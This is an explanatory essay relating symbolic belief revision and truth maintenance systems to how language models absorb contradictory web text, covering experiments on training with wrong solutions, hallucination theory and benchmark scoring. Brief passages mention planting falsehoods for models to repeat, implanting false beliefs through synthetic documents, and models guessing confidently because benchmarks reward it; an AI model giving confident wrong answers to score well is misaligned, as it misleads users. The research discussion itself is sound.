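# What symbolic belief revision teaches about training models on contradictory and unreliable web text

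## Two ways to hold beliefs: stored sentences and trained weights

Belief revision is the study of how a reasoning system should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. It took shape in the 1970s and 1980s among philosophers and builders of symbolic AI, meaning programs that store their knowledge as explicit sentences and reason over them by rules. The builders had a practical reason to study it, because a program that takes in statements from several people, or from one person over several years, will eventually hold two that cannot both be true, and its designers have to decide how it should handle the contradiction.

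Large language models have the same problem on a far larger scale. They learn from web text full of errors, outdated figures, novels, jokes and propaganda, mostly without the devices the older systems had. How much we can learn from those devices depends on how a stored sentence differs from a trained weight.

### Sentences in a belief base

Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, describes a knowledge-based system as a store of assertions plus methods for inferring more. The store, or belief base, is an explicit list of the sentences the system currently accepts, and the inference engine is the program that applies the methods. Some assertions, which Shapiro calls assumptions, come from a user or another system, and the engine derives the rest. Shapiro considers "belief" more accurate than "knowledge" for all of them, since no such program can guarantee that anything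 in it is true.

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) gives an example of contradictory beliefs. A system accepts that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that John and Pedro are compatriots. It infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then it is told that Massaguassú is not a country and is in Brazil. The five statements it was given cannot all be true, but logic alone does not determine which one is false. Pedro may have been born somewhere else, the two men may not be compatriots, or the latest report may be wrong.

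Leaving the contradiction alone is dangerous, because in classical logic a single contradiction lets the engine derive anything at all:

1. The base contains "Massaguassú is in Portugal" and "Massaguassú is not in Portugal".
2. From the first sentence it follows that "Massaguassú is in Portugal or the bridge is safe", since an "or" statement needs only one true half.
3. The second sentence rules out the left half, so the bridge is safe.

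The same steps could prove any other sentence, including "the bridge is not safe". Logicians call this explosion. It matters in practice because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) points out, databases quite commonly contain inconsistent information, from data entry errors or from combining several sources, and no general algorithm can find every logical falsehood. One remedy is to use a paraconsistent logic, which drops or restricts one of the steps above so that a hidden contradiction does less damage. Most system builders also wanted to find and remove the contradiction, which led to truth maintenance systems, which record the reasons for each belief.

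The list of stored sentences helps with repairing a contradiction. Theorists often work with a belief set, which is a belief base together with everything that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) notes that there is only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence in the language. A system that reaches it loses all distinctions and cannot recover them. There are many different inconsistent belief bases, and each still shows which sentences somebody put in.

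The same entry uses two people, Abe and Bob, to show that how beliefs are stored also governs how they change. Both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the first, plus the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. They would give the same answer about either claim. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, while Bob concludes that she will not. Two systems that agree now can therefore react quite differently to the same correction, and asking them beforehand what they believe will not reveal this difference.

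### Nudges to shared weights

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, and has no such list. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest training run, the network receives a stretch of general text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the real next token more probable. Formally, it reduces the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). Fine-tuning later changes the same parameters by training on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

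Nothing in that formula mentions truth. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, found that Wikipedia dated one French title, the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault, to 1515 in one place and 23 years earlier in another. Suppose that 70 training documents give 1515 and 30 give 1492, with no difference in the surrounding text. Write p for the probability that the model gives to 1515. The average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), that is, at p = 0.7. The ideal student of this corpus would hold the disagreement as a ratio. There is no explosion, and no resolution either. (Real documents do differ in their surrounding text, and a model can learn to use the difference.)

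In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training data are public, and inserted passages about invented subjects such as a government of Mars. In the main conditions, the model met each passage, or a paraphrase of it, ten times at intervals of 100 training steps. Each encounter raised the probability of the correct completion, and training on other text then reversed part of the gain, so the model learned each fact gradually. Verbatim repetition gave larger gains than paraphrase but faster forgetting, and the two ended at a similar level. The models were small (one and seven billion parameters), though larger ones learn by the same kind of update. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact alone does not determine when a model learns or forgets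 it, and suggests that when the fact first appears in training may matter too.

Because every document changes the same parameters, learning one fact can disturb another. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) models the network as an associative memory, in which each subject has an internal "key" that points to its answer. The keys overlap, so storing an answer for one subject also alters what is stored for others. Ranking four experimental conditions by the overlap between new and old keys, measured before training began, gave the same order as ranking them by how much the model later forgot old facts. If this account is right, damage in a network spreads between similar subjects, whereas in a classical belief base it spreads by logical consequence. The experiments tested new facts rather than contradictory ones, so applying the account to contradictions is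 an inference, though a natural one.

One model can also hold two versions of a fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "intra-memory conflict" for clashes caused by contradictory training data, and notes that they can make a model uncertain and unstable. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied such clashes directly by continuing to pretrain a model on pairs of biographies of the same person that differ in only one detail, such as the university. Prompts like "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" then let the researchers follow both candidate answers through the network's internal computation.

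Shapiro expects a belief revision system to be able to find the assertions behind a belief, find everything derived from an assumption, and delete an assertion along with everything derived from it. A trained network cannot do any of these by simple lookup, because training keeps no record linking what the network learned to its sources. Researchers have to estimate the link afterwards. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call the question of which training data most influenced an output "a fundamental open problem". Their method pushes the model's parameters towards and away from a generated answer, then checks which training texts the model now predicts better or worse. *DataDignity* (2026) treats the task as a search problem in which a method receives an answer and the full collection of candidate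 documents, and must rank the documents most likely to support the answer.

### What it means for a model to believe something

If a model doesn't store its beliefs as sentences, we need to define what it means for the model to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents that assumed this false temperature, then looked for three signs of belief. The model should apply the claim in tasks that never mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It should maintain the claim under scrutiny, including four rounds of argument with a second model that attacks it. Its internal activity when processing the claim should also resemble its activity when processing true statements.

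A model's answer to a single question can be badly misleading about what it believes. One of their models, trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The phrase "model belief" is therefore best kept as shorthand for a claim that a model treats as true across questions, tasks and challenges. Internal evidence can help show that a model has such a belief, but it is not part of the definition, and the phrase does not imply consciousness.

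Some philosophers set stricter criteria for belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls for an internal representation that is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used when the model produces its output. It also acknowledges that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation.

There is also evidence that the behavioural notion of belief can predict a model's answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet at stated odds. They used some of a model's answers to infer a single number for its degree of belief about each case, then predicted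 the remaining answers from that number. The predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. The word "belief" is therefore useful for describing strong models, but less precise for the small models used in many training experiments because repeatedly pretraining a large one costs too much. Smolin and Wilder also tested judgements about cases described in the prompt, which are rather different from facts learned from web text.

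### How web text disagrees with itself

Wikipedia has editors and a policy of citing sources, so it probably has a lower rate of contradiction than most of the web. Semnani and colleagues drew 700 short factual statements at random from the November 2024 English edition and used a search agent to look for conflicts with the rest of the encyclopedia. The agent flagged 44 statements, and human checkers confirmed 23. That is 3.3 percent of the sample, with a 99 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.0, and it is a lower bound because the agent can miss conflicts. At that rate, the whole encyclopedia would contain at least tens of millions of inconsistent statements.

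Many of the conflicts are plain errors on questions with one right answer. In a separate collection of 331 confirmed inconsistencies, Semnani and colleagues classed 54.7 percent as numerical, and a good part of those were off by a single unit, often a year. Conflicts about medical treatment can have higher stakes. *HealthContradict* (2025) gathered 920 pairs of web documents that give opposite answers to 81 questions about whether a treatment helps with a health problem. Experts had judged the selected documents relevant and credible, so a page could look credible and still be wrong.

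Other conflicts disappear once the missing context is supplied. A population figure from 2010 and one from 2025 can differ because the population changed. Neither is an error, but a model that has learned both without their dates may give the old one. Similarly, the legal drinking age differs by country, and "Alice believes Earth is flat" is compatible with "Bob believes Earth is round". Semnani and colleagues take the last example from their own agent's mistakes. The agent also made errors with dates, rounding, translated titles and legitimate disagreement among scholars. A system has to recognise contradictions before it can clean them up, and that is already hard. On their test set, the agent scored 75.1, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect score is 100.

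Fiction and satire are a further case, because they often contain false sentences that are not meant to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief revision describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears from a knowledgeable friend that the book is a historical novel. The reader stops believing both claims because of that one remark. For a language model, the novel and the remark may appear in different batches, far apart in training, and no step in the training procedure connects them.

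Finally, some people plant falsehoods in the hope that a model will repeat them. Planted text differs from ordinary error because its author can choose the wording, the number of copies and the apparent source, and can make all the copies agree.

### Four responses

Symbolic AI and current work on training both offer four broad ways of dealing with a conflict.

| Response | In symbolic AI | Nearest counterpart in training |
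|---|---|---|
| Retract: withdraw a belief and whatever rested only on it | Truth maintenance systems | Correcting a model after training |
| Reject: refuse the new claim | Revisions of AGM theory, the 1985 account of belief change in which new information always wins | Filtering documents before training |
| Weigh by source: trust some origins more than others | Truth discovery, which judges claims and sources together | Labels that tell the model where a text came from |
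| Isolate: keep both claims, apart | Microtheories, the separate contexts of the Cyc knowledge base | Separate parameters for separate kinds of text |

A model that learns from right and wrong answers with none of these in place provides the baseline.

Different kinds of conflict call for different responses. We can retract a wrong date, or reject it if somebody catches it in time. But retracting the 2010 population figure would remove a true statement, and filtering out every false sentence would remove most novels. It is better to isolate such text, or at least label it. Weighing text by its source is risky when some of it is planted, because the author of planted text can imitate a source that readers trust.

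We can compare the two by function, identifying what each mechanism did in the symbolic systems and checking whether anything in training does the same job. This doesn't imply that a network runs any of the symbolic algorithms. For retraction, one possible test, based on the case of Abe and Bob, is to correct a model's belief that the party supports the subsidy and then ask it how Ms. Smith will vote.

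## Models trained on right and wrong answers to the same questions

A language model with none of the four responses in place still has to give each side of a contradiction some probability. How it divides the probability is hard to study in web text, because nobody knows how many pages state each version of a claim. Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, therefore built a corpus with known counts and trained transformers (the standard design for language models) on it from scratch. Each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and no label showed which was correct.

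The wrong solutions were of two types. Some contained a plausible slip at a random step. Others followed a coherent false rule, which produced the same fault in every problem of the same type. For example, the correct answer to "expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x" is 2x + 15. A random slip might give 2x + 11, and the next problem would have an unrelated slip. A coherent false rule might be a(b + c) = ab + c, which leaves the second term unmultiplied and gives 2x + 5 here. Random errors resemble typing mistakes, while a coherent false rule resembles a consistent myth on a small scale.

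### Measuring a preference for the correct answer

Krestnikov's main measure is the share of probability that a model gives to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + … ]

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced for that problem. A model that copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50 percent, because half the solutions in that text were correct. This holds whether the model gives the other half of the probability to the particular wrong solution it was trained on or spreads it over all the possible ones. A score above 50 percent therefore means that training favoured the correct solution beyond its frequency.

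Comparing the correct solution with just one wrong solution is simpler, but it can badly overstate the model's preference for the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 2x + 15, a probability of 50 percent and gives five wrong answers 10 percent each. It has only copied the frequencies in its training data, and the correct answer's share of the probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50 percent. But 2x + 15 is five times as likely as 2x + 11 or any of the other four wrong answers. A test that counts how often the correct answer is more likely than a single wrong one would therefore score this model at 100 percent, even though it doesn't favor correct answers over wrong ones overall.

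The full measure also has a weakness, because a model that can't do the mathematics spreads probability over wrong answers whatever it was trained on. Krestnikov checked for this by training models on a corpus without false solutions, where the ideal score is 100 percent. A model with 86 million parameters scored 99.7 percent, but one with 3.5 million scored 64.1 percent. A small model may therefore score below 50 percent just because it is bad at algebra.

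### Scattered errors and consistent ones

When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution 59.0 percent of the probability, averaged over four training runs. With a second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once and was solved either correctly or wrongly, the figure was 59.4 percent. Both results show a modest preference for the correct answer. Counting how often the correct solution beat a single wrong one would have given 87.4 percent. On the first corpus, no smaller model scored above 50 percent, while on the second, the preference was already present at 12 million parameters.

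The preference for true solutions disappeared when the false ones followed a coherent rule, and the models learned the false rule about as readily as the true one. Among solutions of equal length, the share favoring the true solution was 46.7 to 49.3 percent across model sizes. Without that control, the range was 43.5 to 48.8 percent, but the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and a shorter string tends to get a higher probability because there are fewer tokens to predict.

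A possible explanation is that a model can work out both the correct answer and the coherent false one from the problem, but can't predict a random slip. Krestnikov tested this on larger models by making the choice of wrong answer learnable. Each wrong answer was the product of two numbers plus an offset. The last digit of one of the numbers determined the offset, according to a fixed table of ten entries. If the table assigned +4 to the digit 3, the corpus would state that 7 × 13 is 95. A model that had learned the table could predict the false answer. All the test problems were new to the models.

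| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| By one false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| By a digit the model could learn to use | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| No wrong answers | 97.9 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

*Percentage of probability on the correct answer, by number of parameters, for solutions of equal length. Copying the frequencies gives about 50 in the first three rows.*

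The pattern holds for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 48 to 49 percent. The models never learned the choice when it depended on all the numbers in the problem, and the share was then 53 to 56 percent, similar to the share for random errors. This is fairly good evidence that predictability matters.

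This result is weaker evidence that the models came to prefer falsehood. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the digit selected, the correct answer still held 65.1 percent at 474 million parameters. The rest of the shortfall came from probability on other wrong answers, so the models may have just become less sure of their multiplication. The corpora also contained different problems, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

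### The compression account and an exception

The first version of the work, from March 2026, explained its results in terms of compression. Predicting text well and compressing it are mathematically equivalent, because a text with probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits. A correct system of rules is short, but random errors have to be stored one by one. On this account, training would favour true answers wherever false ones took more space to describe, but would not favour them over a false system that was equally compact.

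If this is right, the preference for truth should grow as the false system gets longer. In an early experiment, Krestnikov assigned one to ten false rules to problems at random. Between one rule and ten, the correct solution's win rate rose from 46.6 to 88.3 percent, but its share on the full measure fell from 47.9 to 38.7 percent. The higher win rate seemed to confirm the prediction, but ten rules also produce up to ten different wrong answers to a problem, so each one gets less probability and is easier to beat.

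Another experiment used false rules that required a model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, the shares were 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent, and didn't show the predicted rise. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that preference grows with the length of the false system. Compression may still be a useful way to think about how random and coherent errors differ, but these experiments don't measure it.

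The 55.6 percent is also an exception to the main result. A rule with a single constant is false but coherent, yet the correct answer scored above 50 percent against it at every size tested. So models still favor the correct answer over some consistent false rules, and nobody has identified what distinguishes those rules from the others.

One possible factor is whether a false rule conflicts with anything else in the corpus. A false rule for multiplying brackets only has to be consistent with itself, while philosophers who treat coherence as a standard of rational belief usually mean coherence among all of a person's beliefs. When Krestnikov added steps that checked a result using another area of mathematics, the correct solution won 70.9 percent of the time at 3.5 million parameters, up from 47.2 percent. The experiment only counted wins, so part of the rise might be because probability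 was spread over several wrong answers. It would be worth repeating the experiment with the full measure.

### When one side is more common

So far, the corpus has been split evenly between right and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions follow a coherent false rule, increasing their share quickly makes the model more likely to prefer them. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72 percent of pairs. This rose to 85 percent of pairs when the false rule's share was 70 percent, and to 90 percent when it was 80 percent. Counting pairs this way is a fair test because each problem has only one wrong solution. A model that copied the frequencies perfectly would give the majority solution the higher probability every time, so the small model was following the majority imperfectly, with no sign of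 favoring the truth.

Scattered errors did less damage. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with one, two or four random errors for every correct solution:

| Random errors per correct solution | Share expected from copying frequencies | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 44.9 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 36.1 |

*Percentage of probability on the correct solution.*

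With four errors to one correct solution, the correct solution no longer held most of the probability, only 36 percent. But about eight different wrong solutions shared the other 64 percent, averaging around 8 percent each, so the correct one could easily remain the most probable single answer.

This matters because a user sees one answer, not the whole distribution. Krestnikov also had models write out solutions by choosing the most probable character at each step. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of problems, against 35.5 percent for those trained with a coherent false rule. Some of that gap probably arises because random wrong answers split the probability between them. That makes a preference for truth harder to measure, but it helps the user get the right answer.

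Ordinary errors on the web fall somewhere between these extremes. A date that is off by a year has only two likely wrong values. A mistake that other sites copy behaves more like a coherent falsehood than a typo, as does a planted falsehood repeated in matching copies.

Frequency was known to matter before these experiments. According to Krestnikov, Elazar and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model's factual predictions depend strongly on how often facts appear in its training data, and in 2023 Kandpal and colleagues linked accuracy to the number of supporting documents. In 2024 Joshi and colleagues found that models learn patterns specific to types of source and favour statements associated with reliable ones. *Formality Is Favored*, by Li and colleagues, reported the same year that models trained on conflicting text lean towards the more formal version. Those findings concern older models,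 but they suggest that differences in style matter, and Krestnikov's corpora have none between correct and wrong solutions. A model trained on the web can use style as a clue to reliability, which will mislead it when a false page is well written.

### How far the mathematics carries over

The models were small by current standards, and those above a billion parameters were trained on less than half of their corpus. Network design may also matter. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design scored 51.2 percent against random errors, while a similar-sized model with the newer Qwen3 design scored 56.8 percent.

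Ordinary prose is harder to test. Krestnikov replaced names and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs, either at random or with the same substitution throughout. With the fixed substitution, the true paragraph scored better in only 45.9 to 48.7 percent of comparisons, so the models didn't filter out a consistent falsehood there either. The random version gave no usable result. Even paragraphs with a single substitution had around 2,800 possible wrong versions, and a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia text scored at most 5.6 percent on the full measure.

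The modest preference for truth also may not extend to most facts. A model can calculate 7 × 13, but it can't calculate that a French duchy dates from 1515, and 1515 is no more predictable than 1492 to a model that has learned no related history. If predictability produced the 59 percent, there should be little or no such advantage for isolated names and dates, even when the errors are scattered. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

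### False statements from a corpus without errors

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, similarly distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate last Tuesday. They study hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, in calibrated models. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. For a language model, calibration roughly means that pieces of information appear in its output about as often as its probabilities imply they should appear in real text.

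The argument runs as follows:

1. Count the arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in the training data. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, their share of all the facts observed is close to the chance that the next fact in fresh text will be new.
2. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for facts it has never seen.
3. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. For any person's birthday, 364 dates out of 365 are wrong.
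4. Nearly all of the reserved probability therefore goes to false statements.

If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. More exactly, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. This bound does not apply to systematic facts such as arithmetic.

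This theorem assumes an error-free corpus with incomplete coverage, so it does not show that models inherit errors from their corpus. *Innovation* (2026), a later study of the same framework, notes that it has no semantic notion of truth and counts as a fact anything that the source of the documents could produce. By that standard, a model that repeated one of Krestnikov's false rules would not be hallucinating.

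Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They show that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which it confuses valid statements with errors when used as a classifier. They discuss errors copied from the corpus only briefly and informally, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". They note that models reproduce such errors and that training after pretraining reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

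If 70 documents date the duchy to 1515 and 30 date it to 1492, a calibrated model will answer 1492 about 30 percent of the time. It could avoid this by always giving the more common date or by expressing uncertainty.

Current tests mostly discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering "1515" with 70 percent confidence has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, while abstaining scores 0. Under such a rule, a contradiction in the training data could lead the model to express doubt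 honestly, provided its confidence reflects the disagreement.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this behaviour with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). A model that always guesses would score close to 100 percent, and one that always admits ignorance would score zero.

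Rates vary widely among leading models. The lowest that Artificial Analysis lists are 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best overall score on the test in October 2026, according to its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

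A model with a high rate can still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the proportion of all questions answered correctly. Knowledge and willingness to abstain can also change separately. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, but was only modestly more accurate.

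These figures do not show that contradictions in the training data caused the wrong answers. A model may also answer wrongly because the fact appeared once or never in that data, or because later training rewarded guessing. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare questions whose correct answers appear equally often in the training data, only some of which also have contradictory answers there.

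## Truth maintenance systems: beliefs with recorded reasons

A symbolic system can distinguish a conflict between its sources from a lack of information if it records the reasons for each belief. The part of the program that records these reasons is called a truth maintenance system, or TMS. When one belief changes, the TMS determines which other beliefs the program should still hold.

An inference engine, separate from the TMS, does the reasoning. *Building Problem Solvers* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1993) gives an example in which the engine has a rule that graduate students are underpaid and overworked, and the fact that Robbie is a graduate student. The engine concludes that Robbie is underpaid and overworked, and sends the TMS a record that this follows from the rule and the fact. The TMS treats all three sentences as symbols with no internal structure, so it cannot draw the conclusion itself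 or detect a mistake in it. It can, however, withdraw the conclusion if the program retracts the rule.

Suppose that a program has read four web pages about a bridge:

- Page A: the bridge opened in 1931, and Moreau designed it.
- Page B: the bridge opened in the same year as the railway station.
- Page C: the railway station opened in 1931.
- Page D: Weiss designed the bridge, and Moreau had no part in it.

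The program can derive the opening date in two ways, from page A alone or from pages B and C together. Pages A and D conflict only about the designer.

### Doyle's system: beliefs that are IN or OUT

Jon Doyle published the first system called a truth maintenance system in 1979. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes it as giving every belief a node, which is IN if the program currently holds the belief and OUT if it does not. A justification is a stored reason for a node. It is valid if every belief on its inlist is IN and every belief on its outlist is OUT. A node is IN if it has at least one valid justification.

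The outlist lets a program believe something by default. "Tweety can fly" might have "Tweety is a bird" on its inlist and "Tweety is a penguin" on its outlist. The program then believes that Tweety can fly without first proving that Tweety is not a penguin, and drops the belief if it learns otherwise. It can treat web pages in the same way, accepting each one unless something discredits it:

| Belief | Must be IN | Must be OUT |
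|---|---|---|
| Page A is reliable | (nothing) | Page A is discredited |
| The bridge opened in 1931 | Page A is reliable | (nothing) |
| The bridge opened in 1931 | Page B is reliable; page C is reliable | (nothing) |
| Moreau designed the bridge | Page A is reliable | (nothing) |
| Weiss designed the bridge | Page D is reliable | (nothing) |
| Contradiction | Moreau designed the bridge; Weiss designed the bridge | (nothing) |

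*Pages B, C and D each have a default justification like the one for page A.*

A claim is OUT when the program has no valid reason to believe it, which doesn't make the claim false. Forbus and de Kleer explain that a program that needs to reason about falsehood can give a claim and its negation separate nodes, which allows four combinations. If only the claim is IN, the program takes it to be true, and if only the negation is IN, the program takes the claim to be false. If both are OUT, the program has no evidence, and if both are IN, it has conflicting evidence. A language model that gives a claim a probability of 50 percent could have either no evidence or conflicting evidence.

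Doyle's system requires a node that is IN to have well-founded support, meaning a chain of justifications that leads back to starting points without going in a circle. Suppose two pages give a date and each cites only the other. If both nodes are IN, each has a valid justification, even though the date has no independent support. Requiring well-founded support would expose the circular support, provided somebody had recorded the citations as justifications.

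When the inference engine adds a justification, the system updates its beliefs as follows:

1. If the node is already IN, the system stores the new justification, which may be useful later, and nothing else changes.
2. If the node is OUT and the justification is valid, the node becomes IN.
3. The system checks every justification that mentions this node. Some beliefs that have it on an inlist may now become IN.
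4. Some beliefs that have it on an outlist may become OUT, so learning something new can remove an old belief.
5. The checks continue until no node needs to change.

When a belief loses a reason, it becomes OUT only if it has no other well-founded support, and the system then checks the beliefs that depended on it. If page A is discredited, for example, the system drops the claim about Moreau but keeps the opening date, because pages B and C still support it. The system also keeps justifications that are no longer valid. If page A is later cleared, the system can restore the claim about Moreau without deriving it again, which saves a lot of time when the original derivation was slow.

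### Finding an assumption to blame

A program that finds a contradiction has to trace it to its source. Shapiro describes a program that has accepted 100 assertions in order when the 101st reveals a contradiction. The simple method, chronological backtracking, retracts assertions one at a time, starting with the most recent, until the contradiction disappears. If the third assertion is at fault, the program retracts 98 assertions, 97 of which had nothing to do with the problem.

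Dependency-directed backtracking follows the recorded reasons instead. Stallman and Sussman introduced it in 1977 in a program for analysing electrical circuits. Forbus and de Kleer say the waste in chronological backtracking prompted the invention of truth maintenance. When it backtracks, Doyle's system searches for assumptions, which are beliefs whose current support depends on something else being OUT. All four pages are assumptions because the program accepts each one only while nothing discredits it.

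With the four pages, the process would run like this:

1. All four pages start IN. Both claims about the designer are therefore IN, and so is the contradiction node.
2. The system traces the contradiction back through the two claims and reaches pages A and D. It never reaches B or C, so they are not suspects.
3. It picks one suspect as the culprit, say page A.
4. It adds a justification for "page A is discredited", with "page D is reliable" on the inlist.
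5. "Page A is discredited" becomes IN, so page A and the claim about Moreau become OUT. The contradiction node becomes OUT as well.

The new justification also records why the program rejected page A. If page D later turns out to be a hoax, "page A is discredited" loses its only support, and page A becomes IN again.

But in step 3, the system could just as well have picked page D, because nothing in the justifications favors either page. The program would then believe that Moreau designed the bridge, and its records would be in equally good order.

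Doyle's system also has practical problems. Resolving one contradiction can create another, and de Kleer notes that a belief may switch between IN and OUT many times before the system settles. Outlists can also create loops with no solution. If a belief's only justification has that belief on its outlist, the belief must be IN exactly when it is OUT. Forbus and de Kleer describe systems with outlists as "surprisingly hard to use". Most of their book uses simpler designs without outlists, in which the inference engine switches assumptions on and off directly.

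### Several incompatible views at once

De Kleer's main objection to a system like Doyle's was that it could consider only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. Some of his programs looked for faults in electronic circuits, and they predicted measurements by assuming that each component was working correctly. If a measurement contradicted a prediction, at least one of the assumptions behind it was false. The program had to compare several possible faults to decide what to measure next, but Doyle's kind of system would settle on one and exclude the rest. It also had no good way to return to an earlier set of beliefs. The only direct way to drop an assumption was to introduce a contradiction, which the program could not later remove.

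His assumption-based TMS, or ATMS, doesn't mark beliefs as IN or OUT. It records the assumptions under which each belief would hold, using these terms:

- An environment is a set of assumptions, such as {B, C}, which means accepting pages B and C.
- A nogood is an environment that leads to a contradiction. Any larger set that contains a nogood is also a nogood.
- A claim's label lists the smallest consistent environments from which the claim follows.

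The label for "the bridge opened in 1931" is {A}, {B, C}. It doesn't include {A, B}, because page A is enough on its own. To test whether the claim holds for somebody who trusts A and B but not C or D, the system checks whether {A, B} contains any environment in the label. It contains {A}, so the claim holds. This check takes very little work and doesn't require the system to change any of its beliefs.

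If a claim follows from two others, the system builds its label by merging each environment in one claim's label with each environment in the other's. Suppose the inference engine concludes that Weiss had a bridge open in 1931. This follows from the opening date, whose label is {A}, {B, C}, and the claim that Weiss designed the bridge, whose label is {D}. Merging gives {A, D} and {B, C, D}. The system then removes any environment that contains a nogood or a smaller environment in the same label.

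The system finds the nogood in the same way. The contradiction follows from the claims about Moreau and Weiss, whose labels are {A} and {D}, so {A, D} is a nogood. The system removes it, and any larger set that contains it, from every label.

| Claim | Label before the nogood | After adding nogood {A, D} | After withdrawing page A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 | {A}, {B, C} | {A}, {B, C} | {B, C} |
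| Moreau designed the bridge | {A} | {A} | (empty) |
| Weiss designed the bridge | {D} | {D} | {D} |
| Weiss had a bridge open in 1931 | {A, D}, {B, C, D} | {B, C, D} | {B, C, D} |

The contradiction has removed only the environment that relied on both A and D. Both pages are still in the system, and the program can draw conclusions from either one, but not from the two combined. This also prevents the explosion that a contradiction causes in classical logic. The claim "Moreau designed the bridge or the bridge is safe" would have the label {A}. Deriving "the bridge is safe" from it would also require page D, so the only environment for the conclusion would be {A, D}, which is a nogood. The conclusion's label would be empty, and the program would have no reason to believe that the bridge is safe.

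Four pages give 16 environments, including the empty one. The nogood rules out four of these, and the two largest that remain are {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}. The designer is Moreau in the first and Weiss in the second, but the opening date is 1931 in both. The program can therefore report the date without settling who the designer was. Doyle's system would also have kept the date, but it would not have shown that the date follows whichever page is wrong.

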